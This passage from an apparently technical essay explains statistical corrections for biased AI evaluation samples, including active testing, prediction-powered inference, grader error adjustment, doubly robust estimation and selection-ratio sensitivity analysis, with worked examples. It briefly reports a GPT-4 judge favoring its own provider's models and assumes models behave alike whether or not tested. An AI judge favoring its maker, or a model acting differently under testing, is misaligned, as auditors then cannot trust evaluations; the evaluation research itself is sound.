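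On tasks such as labeling a film review as positive or negative, using a surrogate model to choose which items to check typically reduced the error in the estimate by 25 to 50% compared with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a tested model ten times larger. The main failure came from wrong reference labels. On one set of film reviews, a strong surrogate made the method favor items where the tested model was very confident of an answer that didn't match the label. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 worst mismatches and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. The method worked again after they removed the suspect items. An honesty audit with faulty reference answers would have the same problem.

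In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that adapting this weighting to models that write out their answers did not improve on random selection. The surrogate sometimes had high confidence in an answer when the tested model did not. Such items were unlikely to be selected and so had large weights, and a few could dominate the estimate.

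Their alternative uses groups of questions instead of individual weights. A small model answers each question ten times, and the auditor sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers differ in meaning. The auditor then divides the checks among the groups using an approximate form of Neyman allocation and samples at random within each group. Every question in a group has the same known chance of selection, so the estimate is right on average however poor the grouping is, though a poor grouping makes it less precise.

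| Test | Surrogate and tested model | Random checks needed | Checks needed with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. Better allocation would add little, because on MMLU-Redux the method came close to the best result possible with those groups. Larger savings would require a warning sign that better separates right answers from wrong ones, as in the example of the suspicious tenth.

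Both methods estimate the error rate on the pool the auditor selects from. If the pool is a benchmark that someone has already filtered to keep wrong answers, active testing still estimates the inflated rate, only with fewer labels.

### Combining human and automatic checks

An automatic grader can check far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human verdicts to correct a large set of automatic ones. With 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimate is

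mean automatic verdict on all the answers + mean of (human verdict − automatic verdict) on the answers people checked

Suppose a grader flags 3% of 100,000 random answers as wrong, and people check a random 500 of them. The grader flagged 20 of the 500, or 4%. People agree that 13 of those are wrong, find that the other seven are fine, and discover one error the grader missed, which makes 14 errors, or 2.8%. The estimated error rate is 3% + 2.8% − 4%, or 1.8%. It is lower than 2.8% because the 500 answers happened to include a larger share of flagged ones than the full set. The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, compared with 0.74 from the human verdicts alone. Reaching 0.57 with human verdicts alone would take about 850 checks.

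The gain depends on how often the grader agrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and it was right 68.34% of the time. The paper trains a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 and people will agree, so that an analyst can choose which automatic labels to use. Factual errors should be easier to agree on than preferences, except perhaps on specialist subjects. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the method over time, using a few human labels to monitor a question-answering model for deterioration. Its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

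Collecting more automatic verdicts can't compensate for a biased grader. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimated that a GPT-4 judge favored models from its own provider by 0.41 in log-odds, which means it would choose such a model over an equally good rival about 60% of the time. They give no margin of error, and they report that correcting for bias raised the scores of the provider's own models, when one would expect it to lower them. Still, an auditor comparing companies' models should have people check some answers from each model, because a correction learned on one may be wrong for another.

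### When the human labels aren't a random sample

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average mistake is the same on the answers people checked as on the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this assumption fails when the checked answers have a different error rate. Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. If 10% of users' answers are wrong, the grader flags 12.5% of them. If people check a set with many complaints, in which half the answers are wrong, the grader flags 42.5% of that set, which is 7.5 points too low. The correction adds those 7.5 points to the 12.5%, giving an estimate of 20%, twice the true rate.

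Lee and colleagues recommend an older formula from medical screening, which uses the grader's two error rates separately:

estimated error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the formula gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. Selecting which answers people check by outcome doesn't bias it, because the detection rate comes only from wrong answers and the false-alarm rate only from right ones. In simulations where accuracy was 50% on the test set and between 25% and 75% on the checked set, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased.

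The formula assumes that the grader catches the same share of errors in complaints as in ordinary conversations. Users tend to complain about obvious errors, which may also be easy for a grader to catch. If the grader caught 80% of the errors in complaints but only 50% of those in ordinary conversations, it would flag 9.5% of ordinary answers, and the formula would give an error rate of 6% instead of the true 10%.

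The formula can also be less precise than just counting the errors people find in a random sample. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues plotted was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone for Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. By their condition for such an improvement, a grader that is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate even when half the answers are wrong. It must be more than 99% accurate when only 1% are wrong, because false alarms can then easily outnumber the true errors.

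Doubly robust estimation uses two imperfect models to correct for unrepresentative human checks. One model predicts each answer's chance of being wrong from features such as its topic, its length and the automatic verdict. The other estimates how much weight each checked answer should have to make the checked set resemble the target population. The estimate is

mean prediction on the target answers + mean of weight × (human verdict − prediction) on the checked answers

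If every weight is 1 and the prediction is simply the grader's verdict, this is prediction-powered inference. The average bias in the estimate equals

mean of (true weight − estimated weight) × (predicted error rate − true error rate)

over the checked answers. The bias is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. It can also be small if both are slightly wrong. For example, if every weight is 20% too low and every prediction is 10 points too high, the estimate will be only 2 points too high.

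*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on ratings of chatbot conversations. In the PRISM test, GPT-5 rated helpfulness in place of people. The checked conversations were about controversial topics, and the target ones were about anything users chose. In the DICES test, people rated how harmful a conversation was. The checked conversations had one type of harm, and the target ones had several. In both tests, the raters' demographics also differed from those of the target population, and some ratings were missing. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true average rating.

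| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the available ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 7% |
| PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a further refinement | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 93% | 86% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers estimated the weights. Reweighting alone was off by an average of 25 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 points for the plain average. Text varies in so many ways that some conversations received extreme weights. Estimating the weights in one step, instead of dividing one model's output by another's, reduced this problem.

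The method assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome once the recorded features are accounted for. This is plausible when raters skip sensitive subjects and the auditor knows the subject of every conversation. The assumption is implausible for complaints, because users are more likely to report a wrong answer than a correct one even when both have the same recorded features.

### How strong would selection have to be?

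An auditor who knows only the selected results can try a range of assumptions about the selection. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, developed such a method for published studies. They call a result affirmative if it is statistically significant and in the expected direction, and assume that affirmative results are η times as likely to be published as others. They then ask how large η would have to be to overturn the conclusion, whereas the p-value selection models described earlier try to estimate a similar ratio from the data.

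For a given η, the correction counts each non-affirmative result η times. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) compares this to reweighting an unrepresentative survey. Suppose ten affirmative studies each estimate an effect of 0.5 and five non-affirmative studies each estimate 0.1, all with the same precision. The plain average is 0.37. If η is 3, the corrected average is (10 × 0.5 + 3 × 5 × 0.1) / (10 + 3 × 5), or 0.26. An η of 6 would lower it to 0.2. Even an infinite η would leave an effect of 0.1, because the correction would then use only the non-affirmative studies.

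Mathur applied this worst case to 99 trials that compared two types of needle for spinal taps. The newer type appeared to halve the risk of headache, with a risk ratio of 0.50. The 68 non-affirmative trials alone gave 0.71, so this kind of publication bias could not account for the whole benefit, however severe it was. In a set of cancer trials, by contrast, the hazard ratio rose from 0.82 to 1.03, so the apparent benefit could disappear under extreme bias.

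The method works for single items with a few substitutions. A wrong answer replaces an affirmative study, the selection ratio k replaces η, and every item has the same precision. If a benchmark's error rate is E, counting each right answer k times gives

corrected error rate = E / (E + k × (1 − E))

This is the log-odds shift from the theory of selection, applied to the overall error rate. A benchmark error rate of 40% implies a rate of 6.3% if the selection ratio is 10, and 0.7% if it is 100:

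| Benchmark error rate | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 18.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

To find the selection ratio at which the corrected rate would fall to some lower value r, an auditor can turn the formula around:

k = [E / (1 − E)] × [(1 − r) / r]

For a benchmark rate of 40%, this gives about 13 for a true rate of 5% and 66 for a true rate of 1%.

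This item-level version is an adaptation and does not appear in Mathur and VanderWeele's paper. It assumes that the grading is correct, that the model behaves on the benchmark as it does in ordinary use, and that the benchmark questions come from the target population. If they include questions no user would ask, k has to account for that difference as well as the filtering, and knowing the filtering rule won't be enough to calculate it. For the overall rate, k can be an average over all items. To use the same k for separate topics or a calibration curve, the auditor has to assume that it applies equally to every topic or every part of the curve.

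The adaptation also loses the worst-case limit, because if k is infinite, only the right answers count and the corrected error rate is zero. Without some evidence about the size of k, an auditor therefore can't rule out that selection caused most of a high error rate.

Estimates of publication bias in journals are a poor guide to selection bias in benchmarks, because people who select prompts for failure can be much more selective than journals. Across 58 meta-analyses, Mathur and VanderWeele found that affirmative results were on average 1.17 times as likely to be published as nonaffirmative ones, and they put the 95th percentile of the ratio at 3.51. If failures were 3.51 times as likely to be included in a benchmark as other results, a benchmark failure rate of 40% would still imply a true rate of 16%. OpenAI's selected prompts, however, overstated some of GPT-5.4's production failure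 rates more than a hundredfold.

Sensitivity analysis is more informative about rankings, because a selection ratio that is the same for two models can't reverse their order. Suppose model A's error rate on a benchmark is 40% and model B's is 30%. Their odds of error are 0.67 and 0.43, which differ by a factor of 1.56. Model A could have the lower true error rate only if selection against it was more than 1.56 times as strong as selection against model B.

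A difference of that size is quite possible if one model helped choose the questions. On TruthfulQA, filtering with GPT-3 explains nearly all of GPT-J's lead over GPT-3. That lead is a factor of about 1.34 in the odds of an untruthful answer, treating the truth scores as rates. A gap of 1.56 is harder to attribute to question selection if nobody used either model for filtering.

### Combining a benchmark with a small random sample

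Checking even a few hundred random answers can replace the guess about k with an estimate. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 benchmark questions wrong, and an auditor finds 8 errors in 400 randomly chosen answers to real users. The odds of error are 400/600 on the benchmark and 8/392 in the random sample, so the selection ratio is

k = (400 / 600) / (8 / 392) = 32.7

The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

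√(1/400 + 1/600 + 1/8 + 1/392) = 0.36

The 95% interval is ln 32.7 ± 1.96 × 0.36 on the log scale, or selection ratios from 16 to 67. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only eight errors, so a larger benchmark would hardly narrow the interval. The approximation is rough with so few errors, and an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 76.

The benchmark adds nothing to the estimate of the overall error rate, which is 2% from the random sample alone. What it adds is detail about where the errors occur. Eight errors are too few to draw a calibration curve, while the benchmark has 400. Suppose the model stated one of three levels of confidence for each benchmark answer. The auditor can multiply the odds of a right answer by 32.7 at each level:

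| Stated confidence | Right on the benchmark | Benchmark accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Range for k from 16 to 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 200 | 30% | 93% | 87–97% |
| 80% | 150 of 300 | 50% | 97% | 94–99% |
| 95% | 390 of 500 | 78% | 99% | 98–100% |

The model looked overconfident by 17 to 30 points on the benchmark, but after correction it is underconfident at every level. It remains underconfident at both ends of the range for k, so in this example a rough estimate of the selection ratio is enough to show the direction of the bias.

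The correction assumes that selection depended only on whether an answer was right. The auditor can partly test this by also recording the model's confidence on the random sample. Of the right answers on the benchmark, 10% had a stated confidence of 60%, 25% had 80% and 65% had 95%. If the assumption holds, about 39, 98 and 255 of the 392 right answers in the random sample should fall at those levels. If 350 of them were at 95% confidence, the authors must have discarded easy questions on which the model was right and sure, and a single ratio would give the wrong curve. The auditor could then estimate a separate ratio for each confidence level, but with only two or three errors at each, those estimates could easily be off by a factor of three.

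The selection ratio may also change with the next model. Suppose a new model gets 30% of the benchmark questions wrong. The old ratio of 32.7 would imply a true error rate of 1.3%, lower than the old model's 2%. But if the authors chose the questions because the old model failed them, selection against the new model is probably weaker. If its ratio is 15, its true error rate is 2.8%, which is worse than the old model's. The two models' true error rates are equal if the new ratio is 21. Williams and colleagues found that the degree to which OpenAI's selected prompts overstated production failures varied even more between models.

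A new random sample for each model would solve this problem, but 400 answers from each would be too few to compare the models. If the true rates were 2% and 1.3%, the standard error of the estimated difference would be 0.9 points, larger than the 0.7-point difference itself. An auditor would need about 5,200 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Giving both models the same questions could reduce that number, especially if they tend to fail on the same ones.

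### Choosing a correction

The table compares what each correction requires and what it can fix. All of them also assume that the final human verdicts or reference answers are correct and that the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

| Correction | What it needs | Error rate | Calibration curve | Ranking | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Access to real conversations | Yes | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough | Errors are too rare for the size of the sample |
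| Inverse-probability weighting | Every item's inclusion probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some items had no chance of inclusion, or the recorded probabilities are wrong |
| Post-stratification | Each group's share of the target population | Partly | Partly | Partly | Wrong answers are likelier to be included within groups |
| Active testing | A representative pool and recorded selection probabilities | Yes | Yes, with enough checks at each confidence level | Yes, with enough checks for each model | Someone has already filtered the pool, or a few items have very large weights |
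| Prediction-powered inference | Random human checks and many automatic ones | Yes | Yes, with human checks at each confidence level | Yes, with human checks for each model | The human checks aren't a random sample |
| Adjustment for the grader's error rates | The grader's detection and false-alarm rates | Yes | Only if the rates are known at each confidence level | Only if the rates are known for each model | The grader finds the errors people checked easier or harder than others |
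| Doubly robust estimation | Human checks, and features that explain which answers people checked | Yes | Yes, with enough data at each confidence level | Yes, with enough data for each model | Both the predictions and the weights are poor, or selection depends directly on the outcome |
| Assumed selection ratio | A plausible range for k | Gives a range | Gives a range | Shows how much the models' ratios would have to differ | The true ratio lies outside the range |
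| Benchmark plus random sample | A benchmark score and some random answers from the same model | Yes, from the random sample | Yes, if selection depended only on the outcome | Only with a new random sample for each model | The ratio varies with confidence, or the auditor reuses it for another model |
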